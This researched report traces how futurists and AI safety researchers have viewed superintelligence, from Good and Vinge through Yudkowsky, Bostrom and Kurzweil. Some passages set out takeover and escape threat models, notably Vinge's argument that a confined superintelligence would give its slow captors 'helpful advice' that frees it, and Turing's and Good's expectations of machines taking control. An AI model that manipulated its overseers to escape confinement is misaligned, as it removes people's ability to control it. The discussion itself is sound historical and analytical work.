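# How futurists and AI safety researchers have viewed superintelligence

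## What superintelligence means and who disagrees about it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains of interest. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in the early 1950s that machines would surpass human abilities, and for decades the idea's best-known popularisers were technology futurists, most of whom looked forward to it. AI safety researchers accept much of the futurists' picture, but they see the arrival of such machines as a danger that people must address beforehand. The dispute used to concern a distant future, but in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations and ask what would follow it.

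### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his remark that the definition does not settle how a superintelligence works or whether it has conscious experience. The definition does require broad ability, so AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else, does not qualify.

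Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. By their definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify a date because people with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence first and have it do the work. They also insist that even a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations limit any mind.

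Writers disagree most about the lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI). A survey from two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which also describes a 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. People largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI. One, from OpenAI's charter, is based on the ability to do most economically valuable work. Another uses a psychological model of human cognition, and on that scale GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 percent. Some writers hold that AGI has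 already arrived, a claim that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes to confusion over definitions.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also depends on adoption by the economy, which may explain part of the gap. Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement, however. The RAND team found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

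Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Safety researchers fear that an unaligned superintelligence would be such a risk.

### The intelligence explosion

The classic argument for expecting machines to go from the human level to far beyond it dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.

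1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity therefore surpasses them at designing machines.
3. It can design a machine better than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats.

Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as separate premises, so that critics can see exactly which claims to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will soon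 be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. By "soon" he means within decades, which is more cautious than the years or days that some enthusiasts expect.

Chalmers admits that a critic could reject the argument's assumption that intelligence is a single quantity by which one can rank different systems. He sets aside a second objection, that a machine might behave intelligently without really thinking or feeling. He argues that if its outputs are superintelligent, it will transform the world either way.

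The fourth step poses a harder problem, because a machine that can improve itself may not keep making improvements of the same size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, wrote in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar magnitude. If the average is one half, the first improvement leads to further gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the whole chain adds up to only twice the original gain. If the average is above one, the chain grows until it meets some outside limit.

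Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing tendencies in AI research. AI adds research effort, but each new advance demands more effort than the last. Nobody knows which will grow faster, and small differences between the two rates are hard to measure early but have enormous effects later. They also observe that growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve well before it runs away, though the point at which automated AI research would slow is unknown.

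The answer may also depend on which parts of the work machines take over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, and chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first, and it has the shortest delays because the only wait is for new models to be trained. Chip production will probably come last because it requires building factories. An explosion in software alone could therefore begin before the physical economy changed much.

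Speed is separate from intelligence. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which machines of human ability design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. These intervals add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, but he thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

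None of these steps refers to the machines' goals. But Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) quotes this condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Much of the later disagreement is about it.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Futurists often use "the singularity" for the moment when all this happens, but they disagree about what that moment is. Fisher and Severini (2025), two scholars at Georgetown University, mention at least nine overlapping theories in *Making AI Inevitable* and pick out three as the most consequential.

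The first is Good's explosion of machine intelligence, which Chalmers takes to be the core sense of the word.

In the second, people and machines merge. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to extend human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power millions of times. He dates this Singularity to around 2045. He uses the word as a metaphor for change too fast for present minds to follow, not to mean that anything becomes infinite, and he expects people to enhance themselves quickly enough to adapt.

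The third meaning is a point beyond which prediction fails. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence brings "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For example, anyone who could predict exactly where a champion chess program would move could play at its level. If the future depends on minds greater than ours, it is hard to predict for the same reason.

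Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also sorts the uses into three, but it replaces merger with "accelerating change", the view that technology advances along smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts. He lists Kurzweil as its advocate. Yudkowsky complains that people combine the schools even though their strong versions conflict. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that the trend will continue after superhuman designers arrive, which the explosion school denies, and that we can predict what happens afterwards, which the horizon school denies.

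The meanings also differ in the role people play. In a merger, people become the superintelligence, or part of it, so controlling it looks less pressing. An intelligence explosion needs no human participants after the first step. People who hope for the singularity may be thinking of a different event from those who dread it.

### Futurists, safety researchers and the two camps

In this report, a futurist is a writer, inventor or forecaster who publishes for a general audience about the long-run course of technology, with Kurzweil the obvious example. A safety researcher studies how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. Some people fit both descriptions. Chalmers records that Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay, an estimate Yudkowsky later disowned. Bostrom has written both a standard work on the dangers of superintelligence and, in 2024, a book about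 the utopia that might follow if all goes well.

Sorting people into optimists and pessimists hides their disagreement about whether AGI will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini separate this question from whether the transformation will help or harm, and divide people by the first question alone. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, while "skeptics" doubt that it can or will. Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligence, and Bostrom, who warns of it, are in the same camp because both expect it to transform society.

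Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, depending on how much certainty its members claim. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the outcome is inevitable, and weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different curves. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition always levels off, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Strong sceptics distrust long-range forecasting altogether. They include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

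Fisher and Severini trace the split to beliefs that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, though the sceptics' forecasts have failed too. Modis projected that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

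They make a persuasive case that temperament plays a part in the dispute. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between utopians and pessimists to mood and called himself "mildly depressed". But part of the dispute depends on evidence, and there is new evidence since they wrote in January 2025. They relied partly on Acemoglu's argument that a system that learns from people will not outdo them where no clear measure of success exists. Genewein and colleagues list, among AI's achievements in 2026, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This result doesn't contradict Acemoglu's narrower claim, because mathematics has a clear measure of success in that a computer can check a proof. But it is evidence against any broader belief that AI can only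 repeat what people have already done.

### Five views and four questions

Futurists and AI safety researchers hold five recognisable views about superintelligence. These views differ on when it will arrive, what good it would do, whether anyone could control it, and what people should do now.

Kurzweil and others welcome superintelligence. They expect it within a few decades, hope it will free people from the limits of biology, and trust that people will grow along with their machines. People who welcome it can still take its dangers seriously, and Kurzweil's book has a chapter entitled "Peril".

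A second group dismisses the fear of catastrophe and favors building AI now. In a 2023 essay promising that AI would save the world, the investor Marc Andreessen called those who warn of catastrophe either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", by which he meant executives who want regulation to shut out competitors.

People alarmed by superintelligence also expect it to be enormously powerful, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it. They argue that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much to shape this view, and in May 2023 Hinton and many other AI researchers signed a public statement that treated extinction from AI as a serious risk. Those who hold this view want the control problem solved before superintelligence is built, so some of them want to slow or stop AI development.

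Leaders of AI companies send mixed messages. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed Bostrom's book warning about superintelligence, but Fisher and Severini also quote him promising a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote a book on the risks of AI and now offers "Humanist Superintelligence", which he describes as "in service of people". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Altman increasingly speaks of superintelligence where he used to speak of AGI, and suggests that the choice of term is now partly a matter of product planning.

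People who hold the fifth view doubt that superintelligence is coming, or at least that anyone has good grounds to predict it. They include philosophers who think intelligence is inseparable from biology, economists impressed by the rising cost of new ideas, and people who expect AI to be a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet. The question of how to control a superintelligence hardly comes up for them. Fisher and Severini add a worry that governments and companies that think superintelligence is inevitable have every reason to race to build it, and that the race may be what makes the belief come true.

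## How futurists and safety researchers came from one circle and parted, 1965 to 2014

Both the hopeful and the fearful writing about superintelligence descend partly from I. J. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Futurists mostly took up this hope and safety researchers took up his condition that the machine be docile, but many of them belonged to the same small circle until about 2000.

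### Good's hope and his second thoughts

Good worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War and helped build some of the earliest computers. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat suggests that this experience shaped Good's 1965 paper. Machines had helped defeat one mortal threat, and by the early 1960s the nuclear arms race looked like another. Barrat is guessing at Good's motive, but the paper's opening sentence is consistent with his guess.

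In an earlier essay, Good (1962) sketched how people might build such a machine. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with that of a baby Newton for slightly more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected the elimination of disease to lead to overpopulation and cheap robots to put people out of work, so the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused.

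He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

In his condition about docility, Good supposed that the machine itself would tell people how to control it, but people who need that advice are poorly placed to check it. Good did not pursue this difficulty, and Barrat observes that later writers usually quoted the passage without either its condition or the paper's opening sentence. Turing had already been blunter. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him in 1951 as expecting the machines to take control.

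Good ended up closer to Turing's view. In 1998 he wrote a short biographical note, in the third person, to accompany an award from a computing society. He recalled the first sentence of the 1965 paper and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it only after Good's death, from his former assistant. A single hedged remark by a man in his eighties is weak evidence of how he weighed the question. But the reason he gave, competition, was the one Vernor Vinge had made central to the subject five years earlier.

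### Vinge on why nobody could stop it

Vinge had announced a coming singularity in print in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, the argument from competition was new in his 1993 paper, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In the paper, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superintelligence might emerge in a computer, in a large network together with its users, or in people, through close links to computers or through biology.

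He argued that if the event was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation, he wrote, brings such a strong economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge also rejected the two methods of control that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed, confining the machine and building rules into it. He argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He again cited competition as the problem with built-in rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so rivals would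 build the less restricted kind.

Vinge thought that if people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, the result could be "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, but doubted that it was the most frightening. He pointed to the ways people treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human ability put to work as components in larger ones. He thought Good was wrong to picture an ultraintelligent machine as a last, supremely useful invention, because it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

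Vinge still called himself a technological optimist. In the best outcome he could imagine, people would enhance their minds and become their own successors, an idea close to the merger Kurzweil later predicted. He had hoped this path would be the safer one but admitted he could not show that it was. Enhancing a few individuals might create a sinister elite, and people carry evolved habits of deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. Later futurists and safety researchers could therefore both find their view in his paper.

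Vinge argued more convincingly that competition makes the event hard to prevent than that nobody can prevent it. The prospect of an advantage gives rivals a motive to proceed, but that does not mean no agreement could restrain them, and Vinge did not examine past attempts at restraint. He did think people could still influence the conditions in which the change began.

### The Extropians and an argument in 1998

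Many of the people who took Vinge seriously in the 1990s were Extropians, a group of transhumanists who argued with one another on an email list. Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. One of the Extropians coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. By the end of the decade, it meant an activist who worked to bring one about.

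In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion that gives a good view of the circle before it split. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Drexler, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine. None of those five contributed, but thirteen others did, among them the Extropian leader Max More and two younger men, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to each, and the argument then moved to the Extropians' list for two weeks.

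Several contributors doubted that progress would be explosive. Hanson argued that improvements get harder because people make the easiest ones first. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without making hardware improve any faster. Another contributor, More, observed that the world's people already supplied plenty of human-level intelligence, and that it had not yet produced anything smarter.

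Bostrom objected instead to defining the singularity by its unpredictability. If nobody could know anything about what followed, he argued, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good version of it. He proposed that the future would depend on the values of whoever, or whatever, was in charge. A superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake, and he saw no reason to expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to abandon its goals for worthier ones. It could, without contradiction, devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine. Safety researchers would later emphasize the idea that intelligence does not by itself produce good goals, but in 1998 Bostrom offered it mainly as a reason to think that the future was predictable.

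Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view. He told the other contributors that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, and that he would side with it over humanity if he had to choose. He reasoned, roughly, that people do not know what is ultimately good, and that more intelligent minds would be better at finding out and more likely to act on what they found. He therefore thought creating them was the best thing to do in the meantime, and that if there was a sound objection to their existence, they would discover that too. He conceded that this assumes moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he could be suicidally wrong. He also opposed giving an AI fixed goals such as serving humans, because he expected it to reinterpret the words.

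Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this, and that he ought to be careful because of it. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He hoped for a slow transition, which he considered much safer. He worried most about a sudden one during an arms race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good, took very big risks in the final hours.

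Vinge also named a sign of whether the singularity was coming. If programmers kept engineering software in the traditional, deterministic way, he expected large systems to fail under their own complexity, and the singularity would not come. If they began to get results from less predictable, biological methods, he thought it probably would. He guessed that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which learn from examples, became the dominant method in AI after 2012, close to the end of that period. The sign Vinge described did appear, but this does not establish that a singularity will follow.

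### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky had at first argued for speed. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced the essay "Staring Into The Singularity" in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians (Yudkowsky, 1996). He summed up its advice as an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky later wrote a series of essays on how he came to think this and why he stopped. One of them, *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), describes how he grew up on books that defended technology against people who predicted famine or feared nuclear power. He learned to see history as a contest in which engineers raised living standards and frightened people tried to stop them. People who said that technology has risks as well as benefits sounded to him as if they wanted applause or regulation.

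Yudkowsky's first doubt, in 1997 or 1998, concerned molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against, perhaps with diamond walls. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. While arguing, he realised that all intelligent life on Earth might be at stake, a fear that a widely read magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy soon brought to a larger public. But Yudkowsky did not rethink his plans. He already wanted to develop AI at full speed, and he decided that people had to do so for it to arrive before nanotechnology.

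The plan he published shortly afterwards confirms this. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. He set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. He presented these dates as the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, not as the most likely dates. The core design would be open-source, and a new industry of AI tools for programmers would supply labour and money. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation, and considered moving the project to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient. A non-profit institute would pay for the early work.

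The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) describes its mission as building safe advanced AI. But the plan that proposed the institute described nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and AI as the way to escape it.

The emphasis changed within about a year. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* asked whether creating a mind beyond the human level would benefit the world at all, and set out design features meant to make it benevolent. By Burden's account, the AI's main goal would be to become more "Friendly", and it would refine its idea of what that meant as it gained experience. Yudkowsky now expected the first self-improving AI to have the potential for nearly absolute physical power. Three years earlier he had trusted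 intelligence to find the right goals, but he now thought designers had to get them right. He still meant to build the machine and expected to succeed.

Yudkowsky dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He had known for some time that AI might go wrong, but until then he had not really believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He compares his earlier self to a teenager who knows that cars crash but does not wear a seat belt.

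AI developers often said, as he once had, that if they paused to work on safety, someone less careful would get there first. He came to think that people who argue this way see losing to a rival as a real danger but their own mistakes as only an abstract one. Being the most careful project in the field would not help, because safety does not depend on how a project compares with its competitors. He wrote that the only rule that could have saved him in his ignorance was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

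Yudkowsky wrote this account about six years after the event, while working for an institute whose purpose rested on its conclusion, and nobody can check what he felt in 2002. But his own documents from 1996 to 2000 show his earlier beliefs clearly enough, and they are unflattering. The story doesn't fully support the rule he took from it. It shows that an intelligent and well-meaning person could plan to build a superintelligence without any adequate idea of how to make it safe, but not that other projects would be as careless, or that waiting for certainty is the best policy when others are not waiting.

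Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised the last point in a comment on the essay. He thought that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also suspected that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in building powerful AI sooner unless the result is good, but neither persuaded the other.

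### The institutions divide

The Singularity Institute's aims changed along with its founder's. Burden writes that it shifted from trying to create or hasten advanced AI to working on the dangers, though it is unclear exactly when. The institute kept working with the futurists at first. In 2006 it helped organise the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford University, where Kurzweil was a leading speaker. The Summit became an annual event at which both enthusiasts and people worried about AI spoke.

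Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded a separate organisation, Singularity University, in 2008. It opened the following year at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It aimed to prepare future leaders for accelerating change, and had little to do with the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence. In late 2012 it took over the Summit from the institute. The institute then dropped "Singularity" from its name, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and concentrated on research. Burden dates the name change to 2012, but the institute announced it in January 2013.

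Most AI scientists at the time belonged to neither side. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI at Asilomar in California. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel did see value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Its members knew the AI of 2009 as well as anyone, but they made their judgement before the rapid progress of neural networks that began in 2012.

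### Bostrom changes the evidence

Anyone who wanted scientists to take the danger seriously therefore had reason to avoid associating it with the singularity. Burden recalls that even the astronomer Martin Rees, in a book about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

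Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and became the leading academic writer on the subject. For the warning in his 2014 book to matter, he first had to persuade readers that superintelligence might arrive soon enough to be relevant. Fisher and Severini report that he openly rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts. He concluded from the surveys that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, perhaps much sooner, and that superintelligence might follow soon after.

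Fisher and Severini suggest why Bostrom preferred surveys. Kurzweil presents the singularity as the destiny of the universe, and Bostrom was among the many critics who thought this went beyond science. He thought superintelligence would come only if technological trends continued and it proved technically feasible, and he did not think anyone could guarantee either in advance. Surveys suit this view because experts can answer them with probabilities.

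But Fisher and Severini doubt that the surveys freed Bostrom from the singularity's influence. People who answer a questionnaire about when AGI will arrive have probably already decided that the question is worth asking. In the survey Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the two had organised. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged the selection problem. Because singularity thinking was common in the AI community at the time, Fisher and Severini think the experts' dates probably reflected, in part, the arguments Bostrom had set aside. In their view, the surveys made this influence harder to see and made it seem scientifically credible.

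The concern about sampling is well founded. The claim about influence is plausible, but Fisher and Severini infer it from who the respondents were and do not show how the respondents arrived at their dates. Some may have relied on Vinge or Kurzweil, and others on their own experience of AI research. If the futurists did influence the forecasts, the surveys gave Bostrom less independent support than they seemed to, and his case for taking the danger seriously still drew partly on the enthusiasts from whom safety researchers had parted. The forecasts could still be right, since an expert can pick up a correct idea from a futurist.

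## Futurists who expect people to merge with machines or be succeeded by them

Ray Kurzweil, whose arguments about timing Bostrom rejected, based his dates on the history of technology rather than on surveys of experts, most of whom he thinks misread that history. The same history makes him hopeful, because he expects people to become part of the superintelligence. A smaller group of futurists and scientists expect machines to replace humanity and think this could also be a good outcome.

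### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that successive technologies make overall progress exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. Kurzweil (2001) gives two causes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. First, people use the best tools of each stage to make the next, so each improvement speeds up the one after it. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, so the growth rate rises.

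Any single method improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then very little as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to another method, which starts its own S-curve, and that these successive curves add up to exponential growth.

His main example is computing. He plotted how much speed a thousand dollars bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Over that time engineers used five methods in turn: mechanical devices like those of the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, and a sixth method to take over.

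Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks experts miss exponential growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He recalls biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and expected the whole genome to take a century or more. But if output doubles every year from that start, the running total passes the full genome in the fourteenth year. The project finished within its planned fifteen years.

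The genome is a good example of where the law holds. It is harder to say whether a new method always turns up when the old one reaches its limits. Travel also got faster through a series of new methods, from horses to railways to propeller aircraft to jets, but airliners today fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s. Five successful changes of method in computing make a sixth more likely but don't guarantee it. Modis disputes the assumption that a new method will always follow, arguing that growth under competition levels off.

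### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

In both works Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade, so the total depends on the point in each decade at which one measures the rate.

At the end of the first decade the rate is twice that of 2000, and at the end of the tenth it is 1,024 times as high. If every decade counts in full at its closing rate, the first is worth 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the last 10,240:

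10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This is evidently where the 20,000 comes from. But the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If it rises continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The published figure is therefore too high by more than a third on Kurzweil's own assumption.

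Two of his other figures fit the same shortcut of applying each decade's closing rate to the whole decade. He told a sceptical Nobel laureate that a century of progress would take only 25 years, which is 20 plus 40 plus half of 80. With continuous growth, 25 years would bring about 67 years of progress, and a century of progress would take about 30 years. The Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he expected 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. Closing rates give almost exactly those totals.

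The 2005 book also contains a different calculation, in which Kurzweil expects twenty years of progress by 2014 and another twenty in the seven years after that. This makes forty years by 2021, so a full century by 2025 would need sixty more in four years. He could reply that the doubling time is itself shrinking, which would raise all the totals, but he doesn't use that assumption to calculate them.

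The slip does not weaken his argument much. Ten doublings make the rate about a thousand times higher in either calculation, and 14,800 years of progress would be as disruptive as 20,460. The lack of a unit for a year of progress is a more serious problem. One can count transistors or genes, but "progress at the rate of 2000" combines things as different as faster chips, better drugs and new forms of government.

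### The six epochs and the merger

Kurzweil's evidence that progress as a whole is accelerating includes developments from long before technology existed. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which stores and processes information in a new way that the previous epoch made possible.

1. In the epoch of physics and chemistry, atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
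2. In the epoch of biology, DNA records the results of evolution.
3. In the epoch of brains, animals store and process patterns in their nervous systems, and people learn to imagine things that do not exist.
4. In the epoch of technology, people build machines that also sense, store and evaluate information.
5. In the fifth epoch, which begins with the Singularity, human technology merges with human intelligence.
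6. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy throughout the universe to compute as well as possible.

He plots major events by how long ago each happened and how long it was until the next, to show that the pace has increased. Complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. He anticipates the complaint that he chose convenient events, so he also combines fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and finds the same trend.

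This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but all fifteen lists may still share a bias, because people remember recent history in more detail than ancient history. A list that includes both the personal computer and the Web leaves out many Bronze Age inventions of similar importance. Early evolution was slow, so some acceleration over four billion years is hard to deny. But the forecast depends on the last few centuries, which this bias distorts most.

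In the fifth epoch, Kurzweil expects people to add electronic circuits to themselves, whereas most people who write about superintelligence picture a machine in a laboratory that overtakes its makers. The human brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once, but each works several million times more slowly than an electronic circuit, and he expects the added circuits to make up the difference. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an essay adapted from *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that the additions will start in the 2030s with brain–computer interfaces. The biological part of a person's mind will stay as it is while the nonbiological part grows exponentially, so that by the late 2030s people's thinking will be largely nonbiological.

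He has long predicted that AI will match people in 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, a BBC Science Focus interview given after the 2024 book, he says that he first gave the 2029 date in 1999, that people at a Stanford conference then thought AI would take about a century to match people, and that 2029 now looks "conservative". In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a news item on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he still held to his forecasts and expected people to multiply their intelligence perhaps a millionfold by merging with machines.

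### What the merger is for

The case for welcoming this future starts from the present, which Kurzweil regards as bad. People get ill, grow old and die, most of them with less knowledge and freedom than they could have had. If intelligence has relieved such troubles in the past, much more intelligence should relieve much more of them, and everyone who dies before it arrives misses the benefit. Merging with machines would also address the concern of people who don't want to be a superior machine's pets or patients, since they would be doing the thinking themselves.

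The first of these troubles is death. Kurzweil looks forward to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives. He told BBC Science Focus that it would come between about 2029 and 2035. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he named 2032 in July 2026, and that scientists were intrigued but far from convinced. He says people would live as long as they wanted, but he distinguishes this from living for ever, since accidents would still kill people.

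In 2005, Kurzweil responded to the fear that longer lives would cause overpopulation by arguing that forecasters tend to consider one change and assume everything else stays the same. He expected nanotechnology to increase wealth as quickly as medicine increased the population. He predicted that devices in the 2020s would be able to make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information. No such device exists as of the end of 2026.

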